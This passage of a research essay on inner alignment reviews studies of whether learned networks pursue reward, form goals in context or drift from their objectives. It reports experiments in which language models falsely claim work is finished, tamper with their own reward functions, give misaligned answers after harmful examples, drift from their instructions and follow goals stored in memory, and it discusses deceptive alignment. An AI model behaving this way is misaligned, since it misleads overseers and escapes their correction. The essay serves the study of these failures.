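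Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as in the maze with red doors. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require the agent to explore far more than a real agent could, since trying every possible action would soon destroy it.

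In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the thesis fails even for these methods, because they can produce an inner learner. He compared two networks trained by REINFORCE on a two-armed bandit. One has no memory and receives no input. It learns to pull the left arm, and if the arms are swapped after training, it keeps pulling left. The other is a recurrent network that receives its past rewards. After a swap, it fails a few times and then changes arms, even though its weights are fixed.

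The number of failures it should tolerate depends on how common swaps were in training. Suppose the left arm has been paying with probability 0.9, the right arm pays with probability 0.1, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have just swapped. Each failure on the left is nine times as likely after a swap as before one, so after k failures in a row the odds of a swap are

9^k / 999

This is about 0.7 after three failures and 6.6 after four, so the network should change arms after the fourth. Gwern concluded that an outer algorithm that doesn't model an environment had produced an inner algorithm that does, and that has reward as its target. He compared this with evolution, which produced people who can plan even though it can't plan itself.

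Gwern's example shows that Turner's conclusion can't rest on the type of outer algorithm alone. A policy gradient method can produce a network that adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, as the 2016 experiments had already shown. But the example doesn't show that the inner algorithm models anything. Gwern pointed out that the recurrent network could be replaced by a one-line rule that adds up recent rewards and changes arms when the total is too low. The example also doesn't show that the network would choose a higher number on the display over a higher payoff, because the two are always the same there.

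Turner's argument refutes the inference that a network trained on reward must pursue reward. It doesn't show that networks that pursue reward are rare, and it is weakest for the networks discussed here. Turner suggests that an early agent has no more reason to start thinking about reward than a robot that always works in a blue room has to start thinking about blue walls. This is a fair reply for a robot with a single task, since neither thought would help it pick up trash. But in a bandit without a lamp, an agent can use past rewards, unlike wall colour, to tell which arm is better. Outer training will therefore strengthen computations that use the reward input. Turner accepted something close to this, noting that a wide range of tasks could reinforce thinking about reward because it would be useful in all of them, while each specialized habit would be useful only in its own task.

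Gwern and Turner also mean different things by optimizing reward. Gwern counts a network as optimizing reward if it changes its behaviour to earn whatever reward is available. Turner requires it to prefer reward to the task. Bandit networks meet Gwern's definition, but a plain bandit can't show whether they meet Turner's, because earning the payoff is the whole task. Testing for a preference for reward over the task would take something like the repair trial.

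Others in the same debate thought that planning would decide the matter, but whether a network plans doesn't determine what it plans for. A planner can score outcomes by the reward they bring or by the things that brought reward in the past, such as the company of friends. A system that predicts the future reward of each action and picks the highest targets reward by design, and it pursues reward more effectively as its predictions improve. People plan too, yet they usually say they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a simulated life of perfect experiences.

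### The agent that followed a bad guide

A DeepMind experiment shows that a network with a working reward input, and good reason to use it, can still do something else. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with hills, obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent earns 1 for entering the next sphere in a hidden order and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere it enters always earns 1. Of the (n − 1)! possible circular orders of n spheres, only one and its reverse are correct, so with five spheres a random guess is right 2 times in 24.

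In training, an expert bot with access to the order was sometimes present and could disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to continue the route from memory after the bot disappeared. It did this in new worlds with its weights fixed. In 1,000 test trials, every full circuit the agent completed correctly went in the direction the expert had shown.

Shah and colleagues report that when they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, lost more and more reward, and did far worse than an agent that acted at random. The agent could observe its reward, since both papers describe past reward as part of its input. Bhoopchand and colleagues took this feature from the 2016 work by Duan, Wang and their co-authors. After a bot showed it a wrong route and left, the agent also repeated that route from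 memory.

This reverses Hubinger's proposed test, because the reward display was accurate and the guide was misleading. Like the network that follows the lamp, the agent relied on a cue that had been dependable in training. It was still competent enough to find its way around obstacles. When the experimenters turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck in one place. Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* only for failures like following the misleading guide, in which a system can achieve the intended goal but its behaviour fits a different one. Their definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, so the experiment shows that the agent had the wrong behavioural objective, but not that following the guide was its mesa-objective.

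The agent might instead have been pursuing reward while being certain that the guide knew the way. Bhoopchand and colleagues found the result unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. In the calculation about swapped arms, four failures were enough to overcome a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, but if the prior probability of a bad guide is zero, no number of penalties can raise it. An ideal player trained only with good guides would have to attribute the penalties to something else, such as its own steering. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't show whether it had a fixed goal of following the guide or a fixed belief that following leads to reward.

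The agent's internal activity is only weak evidence about which objective it pursues. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron that was active while the agent was inside a sphere, whether the sphere had earned or lost reward. Other neurons indicated whether the expert was present. So the network represented being inside a sphere separately from earning reward, but other neurons may still have tracked the reward.

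The designers never rewarded the agent for following the expert, but they encouraged attention to it by also training the network to predict its position. Without this extra task, the agent failed to learn from the expert. The experiment is therefore not a clean example of a proxy that arose from reward alone.

A simpler version of the experiment gave a different result. To measure how much the agent depended on the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues used the score

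CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's total reward. The other terms are the agent's total rewards when the expert is present throughout (A_full), absent (A_solo), or present for only the first half (A_half). An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows the expert but can't remember scores about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers perfectly scores about 1.

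In a small flat world with four spheres, CT rose to 0.75, approached 1, and then fell back toward 0 while the agent's reward kept rising. The agent had learned to try out different orders by itself and keep to one that worked. It did this with no expert to copy, so it must have been learning from the rewards it observed. In the main experiment, the training program made the tasks harder whenever CT was high, and the agent never reached the stage of experimenting by itself.

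The same method and reward input thus produced an agent that learned from reward in one set of tasks and an agent that followed its guide in another. The order of the stages also loosely fits a prediction by Hubinger and colleagues. They expected that a mesa-optimizer would usually pursue proxies first and might become robustly aligned later, because the base objective takes more machinery to represent and pursue. The fit is only loose because nobody has shown that the agent searches internally. The agent from the small world would be a good subject for the altered-reward test. If it follows the display, it should settle on a wrong order when the display is reversed and no expert is present.

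Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest fixing the original failure by training with varied guides, including unreliable ones and ones with different aims. The agent would then do better if it checked the guide against its own reward. This might well work, but it wouldn't reveal whether the agent had failed because its goal was to follow the guide or because it believed guides are always right, since the training would weaken both.

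## Whether goals can form without weight updates

The agent that followed a bad guide learned to do so during outer training. An inner learner might also form a new goal after training, while its weights stay fixed. Anyone who examined the trained network before then would not find that goal, because it would not exist yet.

### Four things that experience can change

Suppose a robot with fixed weights starts work in an unfamiliar building. Nobody has told it what its job is there, but it receives rewards. After a week it spends much of its time at the charging station. Its experience could have changed any of four things:

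- a *belief* about which action pays, if the robot has found that visits to the station bring reward and would go elsewhere for more;
- a *subgoal*, if deliveries bring the reward and a full battery lets the robot finish long rounds;
- an *inferred objective*, if training taught the robot to work out its job from the rewards in each building, and the rewards here indicate that it should stand by, fully charged;
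- a *lasting objective*, if the robot keeps its battery full even after the rewards or instructions that led it to do so are gone.

A belief or a subgoal serves a goal the robot already had, and only a lasting objective is clearly a new goal. An inferred objective is harder to classify. The weights may contain something like "do whatever the rewards here indicate", as in corrigible alignment, and in that sense the robot has the same goal in every building. But two copies in different buildings would work toward different outcomes, and an observer would naturally say they had different goals.

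A change of belief can also look like a change of goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe *suboptimality alignment*, in which a misaligned optimizer behaves well only because of some error or limitation. In their example, a cleaning robot's objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt. When it then stops cleaning, its owner may think its objective has changed, although only its belief has.

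### The argument for goals formed in context

The case for thinking that goals can form in this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A network can hold an evaluation of outcomes in its activations, or in text that it reads.
2. Experience can set this evaluation while the weights are fixed.
3. The evaluation can persist and guide the network's choices in new situations.
4. So a network can acquire a goal without a weight update.

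The first two premises have good support. Fang and Rajan's network encoded the reward's location, which differed in every environment, and the bandit networks learned again in each trial which arm was better. Text is an even simpler case, since anyone can read the ranking of outcomes in a note such as "keep the battery above 80%".

However, most of the evaluations researchers have found inside networks are estimates of reward. A network that rates an outcome highly because it predicts reward should stop doing so when the prediction fails. Under the third premise, a new goal would have to keep guiding behaviour after the outcome stopped predicting reward. If rewards sometimes change within a trial, a network that keeps pursuing a previously rewarded outcome loses reward, and the weight updates in outer training weaken that tendency. Training does not create this pressure if rewards never change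 within a trial.

The main objection to the idea that goals can form without weight updates is that the weights already contain every disposition the network will ever show, and the context only selects one. For example, a language model is trained on text by honest and dishonest people, and a prompt may only determine which kind of text it continues.

One reply is that the same is true of any learner with innate dispositions. People may be born with a tendency to form loyalties, but they come to support a particular football club through experience, and we don't usually say that they had that loyalty all along.

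The reply is convincing when experience supplies most of the goal's content, and weaker when experience only picks the goal from a short list. Bits of information give a rough measure of the difference. Choosing between two ready-made characters takes one bit, while singling out one of 1,024 arbitrary objects to collect takes ten. If an experimenter picks the object at random after training, the weights can't have already contained that particular goal.

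### Tests that would tell the cases apart

Once the network has formed its preference, researchers could distinguish these possibilities by stopping the reward, making the outcome worthless, moving the network to a new task or clearing its context. Their predictions also have to cover *habit*, a tendency to repeat earlier actions regardless of their results.

| What experience produced | Reward stops | Outcome becomes worthless | New task, where the outcome requires different actions | Context cleared |
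|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about what pays | Fades with the evidence | Stops | Stops unless it still pays | Gone |
| Subgoal | Continues while it helps | Stops | Continues only if it helps | Gone |
| Inferred objective | Continues until the evidence points elsewhere | Stops | Continues if the job seems the same | Gone |
| Lasting objective | Continues | Continues | Continues by new means | Gone unless saved |
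| Habit | Continues | Continues | Breaks down | Gone |

The easiest test is to stop the reward, but its results are also the easiest to misread. Suppose an ideal bandit player has seen 50 successes and no failures on the left arm and has never tried the right one. After f further failures, its estimate of the left arm's success rate is 51/(52 + f), which falls below the 1/2 expected from the untried arm only when f exceeds 50. If it chose by expected success alone, the player would pull the left arm 51 times without reward before switching. It would persist because its evidence favors the left arm and it has no reason to think success rates can change, but this could be mistaken for attachment to the arm.

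Making the outcome worthless avoids this problem if the network gets clear evidence of the change. Psychologists do something similar with rats that have learned to press a lever for food. They let the rat eat its fill and then see whether it still presses. A rat that keeps pressing may be acting from habit, so a language model that persists in the same way would also need the third test, in which the old route to the outcome no longer works. If the model finds another route, habit can't explain its behaviour.

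Clearing the context tests whether a preference depends on the context. A robot that heads for the charging station on its first day in a new building probably brought that tendency from training. The test can't distinguish a goal that formed in context from an existing disposition that the context selected, because both disappear when the context is cleared. Testing with a randomly chosen object is a better way to tell them apart.

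The altered-reward test would complement these by checking what the network was pursuing in the first place. Each study so far covers only part of the table.

### Repeated attempts at tasks that reward cheating

A model that almost never cheats on its first try may learn to cheat within a single context. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues showed this in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) with four OpenAI models from that year. In each of five tasks, a model could earn a high reward only by misbehaving. The misbehavior ranged from flattery to falsely reporting that work was finished to tampering with the model's own reward function. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to improve and tried again with the full record in its context.

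In one of the false-reporting tasks, GPT-4o mini cheated in none of 10,240 single attempts, but in 2% of the runs with reflection. For the other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%, and more capable models tended to cheat sooner and more often. Extra tries alone don't explain the increase, because even at the highest single-attempt rate listed for this task (1.1%, for o1-mini), ten independent tries would include cheating only about 10% of the time. Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to interfere with the reward function.

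The simplest description is that the models changed their belief about which action earns a higher score. The prompt described their situation as reinforcement learning and gave the range of scores to expect, and the reflection step included an instruction to do better. The aim of a higher score therefore came from the prompt, and cheating was a way to reach it. Each run also ended at the first success, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have kept cheating once honesty earned a higher score.

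McKee-Reid and colleagues add that many of the models' written plans were not coherently deceptive. Sometimes a model tried to complete the unfinished work, although the task description had ruled that out. The researchers also did not test false rewards. Raw rewards had a weak effect on the models that Kwon and colleagues tested, so the instruction to reflect may have contributed more than the scores.

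In the next experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o mini attempt a task many times, then trained it further on the attempts that earned a high reward. They repeated this on four tasks in order of severity. After each stage, they tested the model on later tasks, one attempt at a time and without reflection. A comparison group went through the same process with training data from single attempts, limited to the same amount of generated text.

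In two of the three runs that used data from reflection, the trained model interfered with its reward function, though very rarely. No model trained on single attempts did so. The evidence is thin because the researchers stopped a run when it produced fewer than ten training examples, so only two runs with reflection and one without completed all four training tasks.

Even a rare effect of this kind matters for persistence, because later training can encode a strategy that a model discovers in one context into its weights. The model may then use the strategy in contexts that contain no record of the discovery.

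### Misalignment from a few examples

Harmful examples can change how a model behaves on subjects the examples never mention. Researchers first saw this effect, which they call *emergent misalignment*, when they fine-tuned models on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Afonin and co-authors later produced it with examples in a prompt, without any weight update, and explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context.

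In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why harmful examples in a prompt lead a model to give misaligned answers. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports, presented either as an assistant's earlier replies, with a space for the next one, or as documents to consult. Across 64 test questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the examples were presented as replies than when they were presented as documents, where the rate stayed below 1%.

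Some of those questions touched on money or physical danger, so the researchers also analysed 35 that did not. On these, the investment examples produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time when presented as replies and 1.1% when presented as documents. For the sports examples, the rates were 31.4% and 1.4%.

The model's answers evidently depended on whether the prompt presented the text as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues asked it to continue in the style of the investment documents, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same kind of request with safe documents produced no misaligned answers. In another test, a system message (a standing instruction that ranks above the user's) told the model to treat the harmful text as untrusted evidence. This cut the misaligned share from 40–56% to zero.

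These results fit the objection that context selects a disposition. Eight answers about investments contain little information about how to give reckless advice to someone who has moved abroad, yet the model could do it at once. The effect of the investment examples was also strongest with two to eight of them and weakened with more, whereas a model that was gradually learning a goal should usually improve with practice. (Refusals also rose in the longer prompts, which may account for the decline.)

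*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds support from a model's activations, though it studied further training instead of prompting. It describes a small set of directions in the activations that existed before any harmful training. Blocking these directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced broad misalignment at rates of up to 45.4% without further training. Prompts may work differently, since Liu and colleagues tried to steer the effect through activations and got a negative result.

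The football supporter is a poor analogy here because the prompt seems to do little more than select a character. These experiments also involve no trial and error, and a model can give reckless advice without pursuing an outcome despite obstacles. The effect did not appear in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, which showed no difference between the two forms.

### Temporary goals that outlast their purpose

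An agent that pursues a subgoal for long enough might go on pursuing it for its own sake. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this *intrinsification* and looked for early signs of it in *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. They had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The models' instructions were to minimize the emissions of the companies in the fund, but to maximize profit first as a step toward that goal. Once the fund met a stated condition, such as reaching a certain size, the models had to notice this and return to minimizing emissions.

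One score measures drift through action:

drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of available money that the model puts into low-emission stocks in a baseline run without a profit phase, and φ_e is the share after the switch. If the shares are 80% and 60%, drift is 0.2. Negative results count as zero. A second score measures drift through inaction, which is the failure to sell the stocks left over from the profit phase.

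All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had barely drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and only by failing to sell. When later messages also encouraged profit-seeking, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal at the end that conflicted with its original one. This looks like a subgoal that has become a lasting objective.

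Two further experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour (habit, in the table's terms). Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings. Drift grew with the number of these replies, even though meaningless strings can't express a desire for profit. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

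Newer models drift less from their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from 2025 had essentially no drift over 30 steps when messages pressed them to abandon a profit goal. But several began to drift when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In a version with a temporary goal, many models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, which resembles inertia more than commitment to a rival goal.

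Another of their experiments comes closest to testing for a lasting objective. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions, replacing the profit goal with a goal of low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually managed it. General disregard for instructions doesn't fully explain Qwen3's failure, because in a separate test it followed its instructions better than most models when a user's message contradicted them.

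Two features of the design make the result hard to interpret. The context still contained 15 steps of profit-seeking, which the models could have copied. The messages in the second phase also contained pressure to make a profit, which partly supported the old goal. Menon and colleagues suggest that the models may not have noticed the change, since no new message announced it. A stricter test would delete the old trades as well and give the model a new kind of decision.

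Deleting enough of a transformer's context must eventually remove a goal that formed there, whereas a recurrent network's hidden state can preserve the effect of inputs that are no longer available. In today's language models, a goal can therefore outlast its source only in the weights or in surviving text, including the model's own actions and notes.

### Memory that changes faster than the weights

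Hubinger and colleagues saw a particular danger in memory that lasts across episodes. They imagined a deceptive mesa-optimizer, still in training, that does not yet have a complete model of the base objective. It learns more about that objective from experience while weight updates gradually change its own objective. If it has a complete model of the base objective before the updates have aligned it, it can behave perfectly in training, which leaves the updates little to correct.

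Memory speeds up the network's learning, because each episode can build on the thinking done in earlier ones. Gradient descent, meanwhile, reacts only slightly to any single mistake. As an illustration, suppose that memory closes 10% of the remaining gap in the network's understanding per episode, and weight updates close 0.1% of the gap between the two objectives. After 20 episodes the understanding gap has shrunk by

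1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

and the gap between the objectives by only

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

These rates are invented, but the learning rates inside the 2018 prefrontal cortex model were also orders of magnitude higher than the outer rate.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a more advanced training process could react more strongly to a suspicious failure, for instance by scrambling the network's weights or calling in a human. They also warn that an update after a detected betrayal might improve the network's planning instead of its alignment, so that the next betrayal goes undetected.

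The argument about how quickly a network can understand its training also applies to what the network pursues. If experience can write a lasting objective into memory, that objective can change within a few episodes while the weights barely change. After deployment the weights are often fixed, so no weight update corrects the new objective.

One counterargument is that outer training also shapes how a network uses its memory. If following a remembered goal reduces reward during training, weight updates will reinforce ignoring it. The 2016 networks kept no memory beyond a single trial, so training covered everything their memory could do. This protection weakens when deployment lets memories accumulate for longer than training did. Hubinger and colleagues count a longer run, or access to more memories, as a change that a deceptive system could use to tell deployment from training.

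The kind of memory that was called hypothetical in 2019 is now ordinary. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes persistent memory, which stores past solutions, user preferences and reusable procedures, as a standard component of commercial agents.

Stored preferences can also influence unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories that reflected traits such as impatience or concern about cost, then set tasks in which those traits should not have mattered. The models degraded tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. This supports the premise that an evaluation can carry over to new situations, although the experimenters wrote these preferences and the models did not form them from reward.

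*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that goals stored in memory could guide later sessions that started with a clean context, in some cases after 100 unrelated sessions. Control runs without the goal never pursued it. This persistence doesn't require the network to value anything new. The agent may simply read the stored goal in each session and follow it as it would a system prompt. Whether the agent values the goal or only follows it may matter little to the people affected, since either way it acts on a goal that its users did not give it.

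The other way a temporary goal can last is through later training, as in the experiment that trained GPT-4o mini on its own successful cheating. A developer who trains an agent on its highest-scoring transcripts could accidentally make such a goal last. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. So a disposition in the weights is not necessarily harder to correct than one in memory, provided that somebody notices it.

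### Safety tests that start from a fresh context

A test that begins with an empty context measures the model before it has had any experience to learn from. For example, GPT-4o mini never cheated in single attempts at the false-reporting task, so a tester could be 95% confident that its true rate of cheating on first attempts was below about 0.03%. The tester could not conclude the same about the model once it could see its score, reflect and try again.

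Memory can also affect much more common failures. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested personal assistants for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user inappropriately. The average failure rate was 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it, so a developer who tested only the version without memory would have underestimated the failure rate by about half.

Restarting an agent removes a goal that exists only in its context, but many long-running agents compact their context instead, replacing it with a shorter version when it fills up. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined changes in how models present themselves during long coding sessions. Over 169 compactions, the average score changed by −0.03, within the ±0.08 range that the researchers had set in advance as equivalent to no change. In the main comparison, 23 models continued another model's transcript, so the results may not reflect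 how each would drift in its own sessions.

Testers can give a model the kind of memory it will have in use, let it run for a realistic time, and repeat the test with the memory removed. They can't try every possible history, and how much that matters depends on what context does. If context only selects among dispositions already in the weights, testing a varied set of contexts might uncover the dangerous ones before release. If context can supply the content of a goal, as experience determines which club a supporter backs, testers can't list the possible goals in advance, and someone has to keep checking the model's memory and behaviour while it is in use.

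## How far this case can stand in for learned optimizers in general

Many of the experiments suggested so far would be easy to run on a small network that plays bandits but hard on a large language model. The results would matter for safety only if they also held for the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, which are more capable, act in richer settings and may arise unintentionally.

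### Why small networks are attractive

Inner alignment is about whether a network's own objective, if it has one, matches the objective it was trained on. In a bandit experiment, the researcher has written down the training objective and the task distribution, so only the network's own objective is unknown. A commercial language model goes through several kinds of training, on tasks outsiders can't list, and its training may reward behaviour its developers didn't intend.

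For small tasks, researchers can also calculate the best possible behaviour, which helps them tell a wrong goal from a reasonable response to limited evidence. For example, an ideal player may keep choosing a bandit arm after it has stopped giving rewards.

The observed reward is easy to alter because it is a number in the input, and changing it leaves the weights as they were. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats this as a security weakness. An attacker who corrupts the rewards only at test time can interfere with the learning algorithm that runs in context, and the paper aims to train agents that withstand this. Such an agent would be a useful comparison in the altered-reward test because its training would have included incorrect rewards.

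Small networks are also easier to inspect. Researchers have found a complete temporal-difference algorithm in the weights of a three-layer transformer, which nobody can do with a frontier model.

These advantages make the networks convenient to study but not representative. Geneticists could learn about human heredity from fruit flies because both species pass on genes in the same way, but they couldn't learn about language from them. Bandit networks arise in the same way as the optimizers in the 2019 theory: outer training selects weights by how the network behaves on a set of tasks. Findings about which objectives survive that selection therefore have a fair chance of applying to other learned optimizers. Findings about what a capable optimizer does with its objective are less likely to apply, because a bandit player can do almost nothing except choose an arm.

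### Where the analogy is weak

The most familiar objection is that the designers of these networks wanted an inner learner and chose tasks that would produce one. This bears more on how often inner learners appear by accident than on what they are like once they exist, because the result of gradient descent depends on the tasks, inputs and reward, not on why the designers chose them. To measure that frequency, researchers could train networks on mixtures in which learning within a trial increases reward in 1%, 10% or 50% of tasks, and find the share at which a learner appears.

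The reward input is a more serious difference. Many of the optimizers in the 2019 theory would have their objective in the weights, and there might be no single input that an experimenter could falsify to redirect them. A modified experiment could replace the reward display with visible consequences of the network's actions, such as a coin dropping into a tray. Nothing in the input would label the coin as a reward, so the network would have to learn during outer training that coins matter. The experimenter could then make coins drop from an arm that no longer gives reward. This setup would be much closer to the optimizers in the theory, but its results would be harder to interpret, because an altered scene can confuse a network in more ways than an altered number can.

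The narrow range of tasks is harder to fix. Researchers can easily broaden the training, but they would then lose the advantages of small networks. Nobody can compute ideal play for a mixture of programming, household chores and Minesweeper, and a network that could learn all three would be too large to analyze in full. The practical approach is to broaden the tasks in steps and check which findings still hold after each one.

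The widest gap concerns deceptive alignment, which requires a network to know something about what training selects for. Hubinger and colleagues suggest two main ways it could learn this. Training could build this knowledge into the weights, because knowing what sort of tasks to expect improves the score. Or the system could deduce its situation from its input, as an agent that forecasts technology share prices might do if its data included reports on current AI. A bandit network can learn only in the first way, and the most it can learn is a good estimate of how often arms give a reward.

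An experimenter could supply the missing knowledge directly. *simple experiments with deceptive alignment 1* builds a toy version in code. In one run, weight updates continue for 20 episodes and then stop for 80, and in another they continue throughout. A short calculation shows what such a toy can test. Suppose that one episode spent on the agent's own goal during training is enough for the updates to replace that goal, and that the agent values success t episodes from now at γ^t. Pursuing its goal at once is worth 1. Complying for 20 episodes and then pursuing it for 80 is worth

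γ^20 × (1 − γ^80) / (1 − γ)

This is 1.22 for γ = 0.9 and 0.06 for γ = 0.8. Both agents know the schedule, but only the first has a reason to deceive. The toy model can therefore show when an agent gains from deceiving, but not whether training would produce such an agent. The designer has supplied the schedule and the long-range goal, and the main uncertainty is where they would come from.

### Networks that learned to plan

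Other testbeds close some of these gaps. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported the first evidence from a network's internals that an agent trained without a built-in planner can learn to plan in this game. The agent is a recurrent network that takes an image of the board as input and repeats its computation several times before each move, which gives it extra computation it can learn to use for planning.

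Researchers at first concluded, with low confidence, that this network does not search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could read its plans for the boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and editing those plans changed its moves. But they found no mechanism for comparing plans.

A closer look at the same network found something like one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe parts of the hidden state that store, for each square, the direction in which a box there will move. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers erased what these "path channels"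 had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining channels. (There are more path channels, but erasing an equal number still lowered the rate by 41.3%.)

The researchers conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network fits that description much better than a bandit player does, because it builds alternatives and selects among them. The researchers also point to a learned value function, encoded in the path channels. One can still dispute whether the strength of an activation is an explicit objective. If it is, it differs from the base objective, because training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step but the path channels don't represent a path's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because that one connects to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

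That mismatch is harmless, but it is the kind the 2019 theory predicted, and it occurs in a network that never receives its reward as an input. The case is limited because the goal of getting boxes onto targets is fixed in the weights, so the network plans but doesn't learn new goals. Bandit networks do learn from reward, but they show no sign of planning.

Research on chess networks suggests caution in interpreting such discoveries. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, using about 22,500 hard puzzles that the network solved without the engine's search program. A probe could read the player's second move from the network with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the network's representation of the square where that move would land reduced the chance of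 the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that look-ahead could reach seven moves and cover several lines of play, although this varied greatly with the position.

Yet the network doesn't always play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers favoured safer-looking moves, often over a winning sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A bandit network could likewise contain a real reward-learning algorithm that gets overruled, so a researcher who finds one still has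 to show that it controls the choice.

### Goals left over from earlier training

The bandit experiments usually have one stage of training, while language models go through several. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how successive training stages affect an agent's goals. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

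Training did not determine how the agents should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. The main finding was that values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second goal lacked.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level V. In the simplest version, where the network learns all features equally easily, each stage changes the weights w to

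w′ = w + ((V − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²) φ

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for the others. Let V be 2 and start every weight at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 1 each. Training next on a black cross starts from a value of 1, so "black" and "cross" gain only 0.5 each. The black cross now has a value of 2, but the red cross has 2.5. The agent would prefer its old goal to the one it has just trained on.

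The full model also allows for features that are easier to learn or that the network confuses. When Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order accounts for little of the variation. They used one architecture in one kind of maze, with a single training run per sequence. The result matters even if these agents neither search nor learn in context, because it shows that a researcher who knows only the latest base objective may be unable to predict what an agent pursues.

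### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, is the most direct recent test of whether a large model pursues reward. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs, for instance by running automatic tests on its code.

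Højmark and colleagues used further training to give the model beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a prompt stated this instead, a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. For the training, they generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos, that treat a false claim as established fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

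A single new belief gave misleading results. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers saw this happen in early trials. Their solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers feature f and that the developer prefers the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

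gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, developer opposes it) − rate of f (grader opposes f, developer prefers it)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the developer. Users, or a fictional European law, can replace the developer. Most tests used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The main comparisons converted the rates to log-odds so that rates near 0% or 100% would not hide a change.

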